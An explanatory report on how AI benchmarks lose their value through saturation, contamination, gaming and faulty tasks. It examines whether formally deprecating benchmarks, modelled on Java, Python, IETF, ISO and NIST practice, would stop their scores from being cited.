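# Deprecating saturated or contaminated AI benchmarks, and whether it stops their scores from being cited

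## How benchmarks lose their value, and what it means to deprecate one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs that a model carries out on a computer, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. Benchmarks lose their value, sometimes within months. When something is out of date but people still depend on it, software makers and standards bodies mark it "deprecated", which discourages its use without removing it. Some researchers want to deprecate benchmarks in the same way.

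### What a score is, and who relies on it

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure for combining these decisions into one score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that the score tracks it. A score of 85% means that the model's outputs matched the key on 85 of every 100 tasks, which is a fact about the content. The claim that the model is therefore good at medicine or mathematics is about the design and needs separate support. The score also depends on the harness (the software, prompts and tools the tester uses to run the model), so two testers can publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

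Most people see benchmark scores in launch announcements. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Outsiders who summarise a launch tend to repeat the figures. The release timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists GPT-5.1 at about 76.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against about 72.8% for its predecessor. Developers also report scores in system cards, which describe a model's capability and safety tests.

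Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the index. A flaw in one benchmark affects the index in proportion to that benchmark's weight, but a reader who sees only the index cannot detect it.

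Governments use benchmarks as well. NIST, the US standards agency, called them "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked for comments on draft practices meant partly to inform procurement. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give two more examples in conference slides on their study: Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the classification of models as posing systemic risk, and Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, reports that people increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurances that a system is safe.

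### Four defects

A benchmark is **saturated** when it no longer reliably separates the best models because they all score near its ceiling. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a clear example. When its creators published it in November 2023, the best model they tested, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. In data that Akhtar and colleagues collected about two years later, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described the test as "clearly saturated".

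**Contamination** is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. In an early example, from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of memorisation. The sample is small, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

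**Gaming** a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the leaderboards, and said it may also have trained on test data, which would be contamination. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed both charges. A developer can game a benchmark without leaked answers by testing many variants in private and publishing only the best result, because selection alone raises the score.

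**Faulty tasks** have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a broken test. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contains a question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, it is something of a trick question, though probably an unintentional one, and humans get it wrong too.

The number of such questions is less certain than a much-quoted figure suggests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for them statistically. They assumed that a benchmark's average score reflects a single underlying ability, and worked out what pattern of right and wrong answers each question should then produce across many models. Expert reviewers then checked the questions that broke the pattern. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were bad. Stanford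 HAI presents the results as rates of invalid questions, from 2% on a mathematics portion of the exam collection MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of correct hits among the fifty most suspicious items, and 42 bad questions out of 50 would be exactly 84%. The 42 therefore looks like a count of bad questions among fifty suspects. If so, the share of all GSM8K questions that are invalid remains unknown, and is probably well below 42%.

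The four defects affect scores differently. A saturated score can be accurate. A model that answers 98% of a sound test correctly has the tested ability to that degree, but the score doesn't help anyone choose between it and four rivals at 97% or 98%. Contamination makes scores too high, by an amount that outsiders cannot work out and that differs between models because each developer trains on different data. The models may therefore be ranked in the wrong order too. Gaming also inflates scores, but only for the developers who do it. Faulty tasks can make scores too low or too high, since a wrong answer key rejects correct answers and a lax test accepts incorrect ones.

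They also interact. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and progress may seem to have stalled there even though models have mastered the test. A score of 99% on the same benchmark is suspicious, because the easiest way for a model to reproduce the key's mistakes is to have seen them.

A warning that fits one defect may therefore be wrong for another. When a benchmark is saturated, the old scores are still valid, and only its use for ranking the leading models needs to stop. After a leak, scores may still be valid for models trained before it, but not for models trained later. Faulty tasks can often be repaired or dropped, and the remaining tasks rescored.

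### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues made the fullest attempt to count saturated benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks in developers' reports and kept the text-only ones that had clear scoring, had current leaderboard data and appeared in at least five reports. They then added some from the wider literature, partly to have enough multilingual benchmarks, and ended with 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public.

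Their measure, the saturation index, compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The smaller the gap relative to the noise, the closer the index comes to 1. With scores written as fractions, the calculation for a benchmark of n questions runs as follows:

- gap = s₁ − s₅, the best score minus the fifth-best
- noise = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
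- R = gap / noise
- index = exp(−R²)

For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a gap of 0.010. The noise is √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4], or about 0.034, where 22.4 is approximately the square root of 500. Dividing the gap by the noise gives an R of roughly 0.3, which corresponds to an index of about 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, well within the range that chance alone would produce.

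By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Two features of the index make this count less reliable than it looks.

To estimate noise, the index uses the square root of n, the number of questions, where the usual standard error formula uses n itself. Akhtar and colleagues made this judgement call because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the comparison. With the full 500 questions in the formula, the noise for MATH-500 falls to about 0.007 and the index to about 0.14, which counts as low. In the study's own sensitivity check, switching to the full n barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks by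 saturation is therefore similar under either formula, but the figure of 29 depends on which one is used.

The formula also has no term for the highest attainable score, so the index measures only whether the top models are indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring that those models also be near that score, and they call it stagnation when only the first condition holds. LiveBench, which its makers refresh regularly to limit contamination, came out at 0.99 although its top models scored only around 79%. A new kind of model might still score clearly higher. Some of the 29 may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

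The share of highly saturated benchmarks rose with age, from 42.9% of those released within the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend on its own was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more questions were less saturated. The number of citations a benchmark had received made no significant difference once age was taken into account, and neither did whether its answers were multiple-choice or free-form. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer only because they were newer.

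The most noticed finding by Akhtar and colleagues is that private test sets, whose makers keep the questions hidden, gave no protection against saturation. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the whole sample was highly saturated. If privacy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would still have escaped high saturation by chance about 7% of the time, so even perfect protection could have gone undetected. In an earlier version of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues classed eight benchmarks as private and drew the same conclusion. This strengthens the evidence a little, but it also shows that it is hard to separate public benchmarks from private ones. Hiding questions is mainly a defence against contamination, and the argument for it is stronger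 there. Makers of rankings are still moving towards hidden tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its index now rests on private test sets or held-out answers.

Expert authorship looked more promising. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after years of exposure. The study's abstract states this as a finding, but the body qualifies it because the groups differed markedly in age, and the crowdsourced benchmarks were the oldest. MATH-500, which the study lists as expert-written, is also among the most saturated benchmarks. Expert-written questions may well delay saturation, but the data cannot show by how much.

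These figures all describe one moment, and leaderboards change. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, had a low index of 0.22 in the study. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced it in its ranking with a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Saturation is also not always a loss. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when the best models approach the ceiling of a sound benchmark, the models may have mastered the task, though similar scores can also hide weaknesses that the test is too coarse to detect.

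### Deprecated, archived, withdrawn, deleted

People who decide that a benchmark has had its day can do several things with it, and the words for them are easily confused.

Deprecating a benchmark means discouraging its use for a stated purpose while keeping it available. The tasks stay online and the code still runs, so anyone can produce a new score. The discouragement can be a notice, a public statement with reasons, which later readers may not see. It can also be a status, a lasting label on the benchmark that everyone who downloads it will see. Deprecation can be partial. When Artificial Analysis updated its own knowledge test in October 2026, it removed saturated questions, corrected erroneous ones and kept the rest.

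When maintainers archive a benchmark, they stop running it and add no new models, but they keep the old results available. A benchmark can be dropped from a ranking without being archived. For example, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, from its index in October 2026 but still runs it and reports the results separately.

Withdrawal goes further. The creators or hosts take back their endorsement and stop offering the benchmark, usually because they no longer stand behind the results. A record remains of what the benchmark was and why they withdrew it. Deletion removes the files, so nobody can rerun the test or check an old score unless someone kept a copy. Someone generally has a copy if the benchmark was public and popular.

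None of these acts extends to the documents where scores are cited. A developer can still quote a score from a deprecated benchmark in a new launch announcement, and a score from a deleted benchmark will remain indefinitely in system cards that have already been published. The question is whether marking a benchmark as deprecated changes what people cite and, if it doesn't, what would.

There are three main views on what to do with a benchmark that has lost its value. Some people want to formally mark it as deprecated, a position set out most fully in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025). They expect that a visible label with reasons attached would lead most developers and readers to stop relying on it. Others doubt that a label can outweigh the commercial value of a high score, and want binding reporting rules, enforced by a body that can reject or penalise submissions that cite a retired benchmark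 improperly. A third group would keep old benchmarks in use, because a long series of results on the same tasks is useful even after the leading models all score near the maximum.

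## How software and standards bodies mark something as deprecated

Software makers and standards bodies have been deprecating things for decades. Their schemes draw on five parts: a named status, a date, a successor, a warning at the point of use, and an eventual cutoff, after which the deprecated item stops working or others stop accepting it. Few schemes have all five, and some of the parts are hard to apply to benchmark scores.

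### One Java function, from warning to removal

In the programming language Java, a built-in function called `Thread.stop` let one part of a running program halt another. This was dangerous because the halted part might have been halfway through changing data that the rest of the program needed. Java's developers deprecated the function in version 1.2, in 1998. It still worked, but programmers who used it got a warning from the compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program.

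For almost two decades, nobody could be sure what such a warning meant. The engineer Stuart Marks (2014) wrote in *JEP 277*, the proposal that reformed the system, that everybody was confused about deprecation and "nobody took it seriously". The label covered both dangerous functions, such as `Thread.stop`, and harmless ones that the developers had renamed. In 2021 slides for Oracle, the company that leads Java's development, Marks recalled that programmers gave each other opposite advice. Some avoided deprecated functions because they might disappear, while others told colleagues not to worry because Java's owners had never removed anything and never would.

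The reform came with Java 9 in 2017 and added two fields to the label. The first, `since`, records the version in which the function became deprecated. The second, `forRemoval`, is true if the maintainers intend to remove the function in a future release. If it is false, the default, they advise against using the function but have no plan to remove it.

The compiler prints a different warning in each case, and programmers have to silence the two separately. To explain why, Marks described a programmer who sees an ordinary warning, decides that the function is good enough and switches the warning off. If the maintainers later scheduled the function for removal and the old setting silenced the new warning too, the programmer would learn of the removal only when the program broke.

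Earlier drafts of the proposal had a field for the reason for deprecation, with codes such as "dangerous", "obsolete" and "superseded", and another for the replacement. Marks dropped the codes because he found such judgements too subjective for a fixed list. He dropped the replacement field because, in practice, no new function is an exact substitute for an old one. He wanted maintainers to explain both in the documentation, where they have room to discuss the trade-offs.

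The reformed system still had two weaknesses. First, only people who compile code see the compiler's warnings, so someone running an already compiled program may find that it suddenly fails after an upgrade. The proposal therefore included a tool called `jdeprscan`, which searches compiled programs for deprecated functions. Second, some projects treat every warning as an error, so deprecating a widely used function can create a great deal of work. According to Marks, this made it nearly impossible to deprecate functions that were obsolete but popular.

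According to Bateman's *Remove Thread.stop*, the maintainers marked `Thread.stop` for removal in version 18, changed it in version 20 so that it only raised an error, and removed it in version 26, released in 2026. Marks had meant the removal flag for functions due to be removed in the next release, but `Thread.stop` had it for eight releases. Bateman's *Release Note* explains that new code calling the function no longer compiles, and that programs compiled earlier fail when they reach the call. The whole process took about 27 years. The maintainers also removed the page that explained the deprecation, though people who study old code might still have wanted it.

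### Python's waiting periods and the web's two dates

*PEP 387* (Peterson, 2009), which other developers have since revised, sets a minimum wait for removing features from the programming language Python. A developer who wants to remove a feature first discusses the plan in public, then adds a warning that appears when a program uses the feature. The warning should name the release in which the change will happen and link to a page for feedback. After at least two yearly releases, and preferably five years, the developer removes the feature unless the feedback has changed the plan. Python's steering council can shorten the wait in extreme cases, for example when a feature is dangerously broken or insecure.

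In 2023, Python's policy gained a milder category called soft deprecation. Programmers should not use a soft-deprecated feature in new code, but it remains safe in existing code. The maintainers still test and document the feature, but they no longer improve it and have no plan to remove it. Python prints no warning when a program uses it.

In the developers' discussion *Formalize the concept of "soft deprecation" (don't schedule removal) in PEP 387*, one participant defended the absence of a warning with the example of `optparse`, an old module for reading command-line options. Its existing users did not need to do anything. The advice was for people who had not yet adopted it, and they would not see a warning that appeared only when a program ran the module. The participant therefore considered warning current users to be "targetting the wrong group of people".

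Web services can send a deprecation notice with every reply, because their users' programs have to contact the owner's server each time. The notice is a header, a short labelled line sent with the reply. *RFC 9745* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a Deprecation header, which gives the date on which a service was or will be deprecated. The owner can add a link to documentation about the reasons and the replacement. A separate Sunset header, defined in *RFC 8594* (Wilde, 2019), gives the date on which the service is likely to stop responding. In one example in *RFC 9745*, the deprecation date is 30 June 2023 and the sunset date is 30 June 2024, so users have a year to move.

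Both headers are hints and do not change how the service behaves, so a program that does not read them will run as usual until the service disappears. The scope of a notice can also be unclear. An owner may put the header only on a service's home page but intend it for the whole service. Wilde pointed out that users who do not know this convention will think the notice covers only that page.

### Standards that stay in print

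The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical rules as numbered documents called RFCs, and never edits or deletes one after publication. When a newer RFC replaces an older one, the IETF's website shows "Obsoleted by" and the new number beside the old document. The IETF can also change an RFC's status to "Historic". Neither label is added to the original text file, so someone who opens a saved copy won't see them.

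A standard can be replaced years before it is forbidden. Version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, replaced versions 1.0 and 1.1 in 2008. In 2015 the IETF advised that software should not use the old versions if a newer one was available. In March 2021, Moriarty and Farrell (2021) moved both to Historic status in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* and wrote of each that it "MUST NOT be used". One reason was that the old versions depended on SHA-1, a method for detecting tampering that an attacker could defeat with about 2⁷⁷ operations, well below the modern safety margin.

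The IETF has no inspectors, but computers that follow its 2021 ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1 also enforce it. A TLS connection begins with a greeting that states a version number. A computer that receives a greeting for either banned version must reply with an error and close the connection. Anyone still using those versions therefore cannot connect to systems that follow the ban. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that some older systems would no longer be able to connect.

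Eighty-four other RFCs, on subjects from email to internet telephony, referred to TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and Moriarty and Farrell amended them all at once. Where an RFC required one of the old versions as a minimum, they substituted version 1.2. They also removed statements that TLS 1.0 was the most widely deployed version. They included RFCs that were already obsolete, to make clear that people who still relied on those should use modern TLS too. The IETF could make these changes because it controlled nearly all the documents, though it needed a separate editor's permission for six of them.

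The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and its national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A withdrawn standard stays in ISO's catalogue, marked "Withdrawn", with a link to the newer edition if there is one. Each edition's name includes its year, so readers can tell whether a contract refers to ISO 9001:2008 or ISO 9001:2015, two editions of a quality management standard. ISO does not certify companies, so other organizations have to refuse the old edition. After the 2015 edition appeared, certification bodies gave companies three years to switch, and certificates for the 2008 edition expired in September 2018.

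### NIST's ladder and legacy use

NIST publishes guidance on which cryptographic algorithms, the methods for encrypting and signing data, US federal agencies may use. Other organisations can follow it voluntarily. Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, defined four statuses:

- **Acceptable:** the algorithm is safe to use, with no known security risk if the user follows the guidance.
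- **Deprecated:** people may still use it, but they must accept some security risk.
- **Disallowed:** people may no longer use it to protect data.
- **Legacy use:** people may use it only to process data that already has this protection, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

The same algorithm can have one status for protecting new data and another for reading old data. In March 2019, NIST deprecated encryption with Triple DES, an old encryption method. Existing applications could keep encrypting with it until the end of 2023, but new ones could not start. After that date, NIST disallowed encryption with Triple DES but still allowed decryption as legacy use. Banning decryption as well would have cut agencies off from their own archives and hardly improved security, because an attacker who can break Triple DES may already have copied the files.

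Legacy use doesn't mean that old data can be trusted. A draft revision of NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) advises that software should by default treat such data as no more secure than unprotected data and show users a clear difference on screen. If a file's encryption is weak, an outsider may already have read it, so the remedy is to tell the user and replace any passwords or keys the file contained. Someone may also forge a weak signature today and backdate it, so the draft suggests treating the signature as invalid even if it passes the mathematical check. An exception may be possible when other evidence, such as secure log files, shows that the signature dates from before the algorithm lost its approval.

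For a benchmark, legacy use would mean that people can still read and analyse old results but should not produce new ones. NIST's default of treating old data as unprotected would be too strict for a saturated benchmark, whose old scores are still valid. A leaked benchmark is more like a weak signature, because an old score is credible only with evidence that the model was trained before the leak, such as a public release before that date. The comparison fits faulty tasks less well, because a wrong answer key was wrong from the first day and an early date doesn't make a score more credible.

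NIST announces changes years ahead. Its October 2026 report on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), covers the retirement of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of today's internet traffic. NIST will deprecate both after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

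NIST also labels its own outdated documents. It added a cover sheet to the file of *Transitions* (2015), an earlier edition of the cryptography guidance, giving the withdrawal date and the name of the edition that replaced it. Anyone who downloads the old file now sees this sheet first, but copies saved before March 2019 do not include it.

### Which parts a benchmark could have

The table compares three of these cases with what is possible for a benchmark.

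| Part | `Thread.stop` in Java | TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | Triple DES encryption | A benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named state | Deprecated, then deprecated for removal | Obsolete, then Historic | Deprecated, then disallowed | Possible |
| Date | Version number on the label | 2008 and 2021 | End of 2023 | Possible, but a leak may predate the notice |
| Successor | Explained in the documentation | TLS 1.2, then 1.3 | AES, a newer method | Possible, but scores are not interchangeable |
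| Warning at the point of use | Compiler message | None in the standard | None in the guidance | Possible for people who run the test |
| Refusal | Error, then removal | Other computers close the connection | Federal agencies may not use it | Only by those who accept or publish scores |

A benchmark's maintainers could add a named state today by editing its web page and code repository, but nobody controls all the copies. Java's maintainers decide what is in Java, whereas a popular benchmark exists in many versions on different sites and in different harnesses, and its creators may have moved on to other work. An outsider who finds a fault can publish a notice but cannot change the label on someone else's repository.

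The deprecation status should also be specific. Java used one label for every kind of problem, which confused programmers for years, and benchmarks have at least four kinds of defect. It would help to tie each status to an action, as NIST does. A saturated benchmark could then be deprecated for ranking the leading models but still acceptable for testing small ones. The reason for deprecation matters more than it does in Java, because readers need it to judge which old scores are still sound.

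A deprecated benchmark needs the date of the notice and, if it leaked, the date from which its scores are suspect, which may be earlier. The long waiting periods used elsewhere would not suit benchmarks. Python's minimum waiting period is two years, and the best score on GPQA more than doubled in about that time. Five years of warnings would outlast the useful life of many benchmarks. Waiting is also less necessary because deprecating a benchmark doesn't break anyone's software.

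Naming a successor to a benchmark is easy, but Marks's objection to a replacement field applies more strongly to benchmarks than to software. A programmer who switches to a newer function can usually get the same job done, whereas a model's score of 90% on an old benchmark is little help in predicting its score on a new one.

Harnesses are the natural place for a warning because testers have to run one to get a score, just as programmers have to run a compiler to build a program. In 2025, the leading harnesses had no standard deprecation flag. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, let maintainers give each task a version number, which helps people notice when a change has affected the scores. Inspect, the British institute's software, also had version numbers. Both accepted free-form notes about a task, but writing "deprecated" there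 would not have made the software print a warning.

Hugging Face, the main public host for AI datasets, had no standard status field for datasets either. Model owners could name a newer version, and the old model's page would then link to it, but dataset owners had to write their own notices at the top of the description. The page for ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, carried a notice that the dataset was defunct because its source data had become unavailable. The notice did not cover whether scores on the dataset were still meaningful. A status field takes only a few lines of code, so any of these projects may have added one since.

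Even a good flag in a harness would reach only the person who runs the test, who may have a sound reason to run it, like the existing users of `optparse`. The people who most need the warning write the launch announcement, copy its figures into a comparison or read them in the news, and they don't run the harness. The software could save the warning next to the score in the results file, but anyone who typed only the number into a chart would leave the warning behind.

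The nearest precedent is `jdeprscan`, which scans compiled programs for deprecated functions. A similar tool could search announcements and system cards for the names of deprecated benchmarks. It would need a public list of benchmarks and their statuses, and would have to distinguish closely related benchmarks, such as MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro.

Refusal to run is the hardest part of software deprecation to copy for benchmarks. A harness could refuse to run a deprecated benchmark unless the tester supplied a special option, but Marks rejected a similar idea for Java because he expected most developers to just supply the option. Testers could also use an older copy of the harness, and blocking new runs would not affect existing scores.

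Refusal works for TLS because a connection needs two computers, and either can close it. A company can quote a score on its own website without anyone's cooperation, but a leaderboard, journal or regulator can reject a score submitted to it. Some organisations that run computer performance benchmarks already reject results from retired tests.

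## The case for a formal deprecation status

The faults of popular benchmarks are often public, but they are recorded in scattered places. A research group might publish a list of a benchmark's wrong answers, and a ranking site might drop the benchmark, but someone who downloads the tasks a year later would see neither. Supporters of a formal deprecation status want the decision to deprecate a benchmark, and the reasons for it, to appear where people already look for the benchmark. Their approach is the easiest of the three to try because they can start without the power to reject anyone's scores.

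### From datasets to benchmarks

The proposal began with the datasets that researchers use to train and test models. In 2022, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and five colleagues described several datasets that kept circulating after deprecation, and the technical, legal, ethical and organisational problems that followed. They proposed a standard procedure in which the people retiring a dataset would document the risks behind the decision, a plan for limiting the disruption, a timetable, a way to appeal, and rules for what happens to the data afterwards. Publishers would check new papers for deprecated datasets, and a central repository would archive datasets and record every change or deprecation.

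Two years later, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reported that researchers still could not always tell whether a dataset was acceptable to use. It suggests that the websites that already host datasets should provide this information. Creators would send the host a standard report explaining why they had deprecated a dataset, and the host would keep a page with that report and the dataset's original description. The page would be linked to the dataset's DOI, a permanent identifier like those publishers give to articles, so people could still find the explanation after the files were gone. Java's maintainers, by contrast, removed the page that explained why `Thread.stop` was dangerous.

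In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, Ayrton San Joaquin, Rokas Gipiškis, Leon Staufer and Ariel Gil adapt this framework to benchmarks and argue that bad ones survive through inertia. Some remain standard only because a famous model once did well on them, as the neural network AlexNet did on the image collection ImageNet. Companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models score well, and switching breaks the continuity of leaderboards and complicates publicity. Benchmark creators may want to protect their earlier work and reputations. Usually nobody checks whether a benchmark is still valid, because no regulator requires it.

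They also argue that a benchmark is cheaper to retire than a training dataset. Developers may have to retrain the models they built with a retired dataset, whereas a tester can run a replacement benchmark on the same models straight away, provided those models are still available. This is a good answer to the worry that deprecation would be disruptive, at least for recent models.

San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecation" in a stronger sense than programmers do, to mean that people should avoid using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. Programmers can keep using a deprecated Java function for decades, but a developer who followed this advice would stop running the benchmark at once. On NIST's scale for encryption methods, this is closer to "disallowed" with an exception for legacy use. San Joaquin and colleagues would still authorise some uses, such as archiving, legal investigations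 and research on benchmarks themselves. But nobody controls every copy of a public benchmark, so in practice the authorisation would also be only advice.

The strong sense also conflicts with another part of their proposal. They want lists of deprecated benchmarks to depend on context, since a benchmark may be unfit for one purpose and fine for another. Telling everyone to stop using a saturated benchmark such as GPQA would be wrong for people who test small models on it. The narrower label, "deprecated for this purpose", fits the evidence better.

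### Seven reasons to deprecate

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven criteria, three of which match defects that other researchers have documented at length: saturation (with MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval as examples), contamination, and a high rate of annotation errors, which are mistakes by people or software in writing and labelling the questions. In 2024, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed from MMLU's virology section, but in only 6.49% of MMLU questions overall. One section of a benchmark can therefore be useless while the total score is only slightly off, which is a reason to deprecate individual sections as well as whole benchmarks.

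The other four criteria are less familiar:

- **Statistical bias:** a lopsided mix of answers lets a model score well without the ability. If 95 of 100 records in an anomaly-detection test are harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" scores 95% and finds nothing.
- **Task obsolescence:** the task has been solved or no longer matters. BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, gives as much weight to unscrambling letters into words as to reasoning about causes.
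- **Invalidated assumptions:** the field has moved away from what the creators took for granted. The needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a model can find one planted fact in a long text, whereas real systems that look things up usually have to find several facts and reason across them.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of a task or its labels changes over the years, but the benchmark stays as it was on the day of its release.

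San Joaquin and colleagues mention the Llama 4 affair as part of the problem, but gaming is not on the list. They expect others to add to the list.

None of the criteria has a numerical threshold for, say, how many wrong answers are too many or how close together the top scores must be. San Joaquin and colleagues leave thresholds out on purpose. They compare the criteria to case law, in which precedent and experience gradually settle what counts. Critics can reply that a status without thresholds will be arbitrary, and that any developer will raise this objection when its favourite benchmark is about to be deprecated.

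Existing measurements give the critics some support. Akhtar and colleagues say their saturation categories are not strict thresholds. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, fewer than half of their 60 benchmarks (48.3%) stayed in the same category.

The same thing happens with SWE-bench Verified. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Vals AI, a company that tests models, put the best model at 97.0% in September 2026 and the fifth-best at 95.4%. With 500 tasks, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues comes to about 0.92, which counts as very high, but with the usual formula for the standard error it comes to about 0.17, which counts as low. A rule that deprecated every benchmark above 0.7 would retire or keep this one depending on the choice of formula, which few readers would notice.

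The objection succeeds against automatic rules, but it has less force against a reasoned judgement that people can inspect, which is what San Joaquin and colleagues propose. They draw a comparison with case law, but precedents build up because courts publish their decisions and later courts have to take account of them. AI benchmarks have no court, so somebody would have to keep the record and apply it consistently.

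Staufer and a different group of colleagues suggested a partial solution in a 2025 paper on audit cards, which are short records of how an evaluation was done. They argued that an evaluation should come with conditions for deprecating it. A benchmark's creators could announce at release that they will stop using it to rank leading models once the top five are within two points of each other. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but they would have chosen it before anyone knew which company it would hurt.

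### Assessing, reporting and notifying

The framework has three phases. During assessment, the people responsible for a benchmark regularly look at how scores are rising, read published criticism and ask users for their views. If they find a problem, they work out which parts are still valid and choose between partial and full deprecation.

Partial deprecation is often enough for contamination and statistical bias. Maintainers can remove leaked questions, rebalance the answers or vary details at random so that a memorised answer no longer works. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually require full deprecation, because correcting individual questions won't make the benchmark relevant. The choice for annotation errors depends on how many there are. San Joaquin and colleagues don't recommend either partial or full deprecation for saturation. Maintainers can remove the easy questions,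 as Artificial Analysis did with its own knowledge test, but this changes what the score means.

In the **reporting** phase, the maintainers write a deprecation report with their reasons, the evidence and instructions for users. For the **notification** phase that follows, San Joaquin and colleagues want the report announced in the channels where the creators first published the benchmark. They also want catalogues and papers to mark deprecated benchmarks visibly, as journals mark retracted articles. Users whose evaluations may now be invalid, especially in critical systems, should receive a direct message.

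They also ask for a version number beside the benchmark's name wherever it is mentioned, like the year in ISO 9001:2008. This is the only part of the proposal that could appear with a score in a launch announcement. The announcement's writer would have to include the number, but that is a small request, and editors and journalists could easily notice when it is missing.

Creators would write a deprecation plan when they release a benchmark, say how they will archive the data and code, and name a contact person. If the creators later moved on, whoever took over would still have the files and a record of what the benchmark was for.

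### A sample report and its successor

San Joaquin and colleagues include two sample reports that describe real faults but an invented deprecation. The longer one, summarised in the table, covers the original SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and asks for a code change, which must pass tests the model cannot see.

| Field | Entry in the sample report |
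|---|---|
| Issuing authority | An unnamed governance institution, with an email address |
| Version and link | SWE-bench v1.0, with a link to its code repository |
| Developers | Jimenez and colleagues, Princeton |
| Affected parts | A subset of the tasks |
| Justification | OpenAI's reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that may reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in all |
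| Timeline | Announced in May 2025, in effect from November 2025 |
| Alternative | SWE-bench Verified |
| Future use | Switch to the alternative, drop the deprecated tasks, and use the others with caution |
| Old results | No longer valid for comparison |

Readers learn far more from this sample report than from a one-word label, including what to do with old scores, but it needs some changes before it can serve as a model for real reports. It is classed as a partial deprecation although the reviewers discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks they checked, and San Joaquin and colleagues say elsewhere that large-scale flaws may require full deprecation. It doesn't identify the faulty tasks, so testers couldn't exclude them using the report alone. San Joaquin and colleagues also say that a report from a governance body should explain how to appeal, and that every report should explain how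 to get permission for continued use, but the sample has no field for either.

The entry on old results is too sweeping. If testers recorded which tasks each model solved, they could drop the faulty ones and recalculate the score. The second sample report recommends a similar approach for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, with users excluding faulty tasks from their analyses and reassessing models on a filtered set, which the report links to. It found that 4.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks contained the exact solution in their description, 10.0% lacked critical information and 5.0% included a misleading solution.

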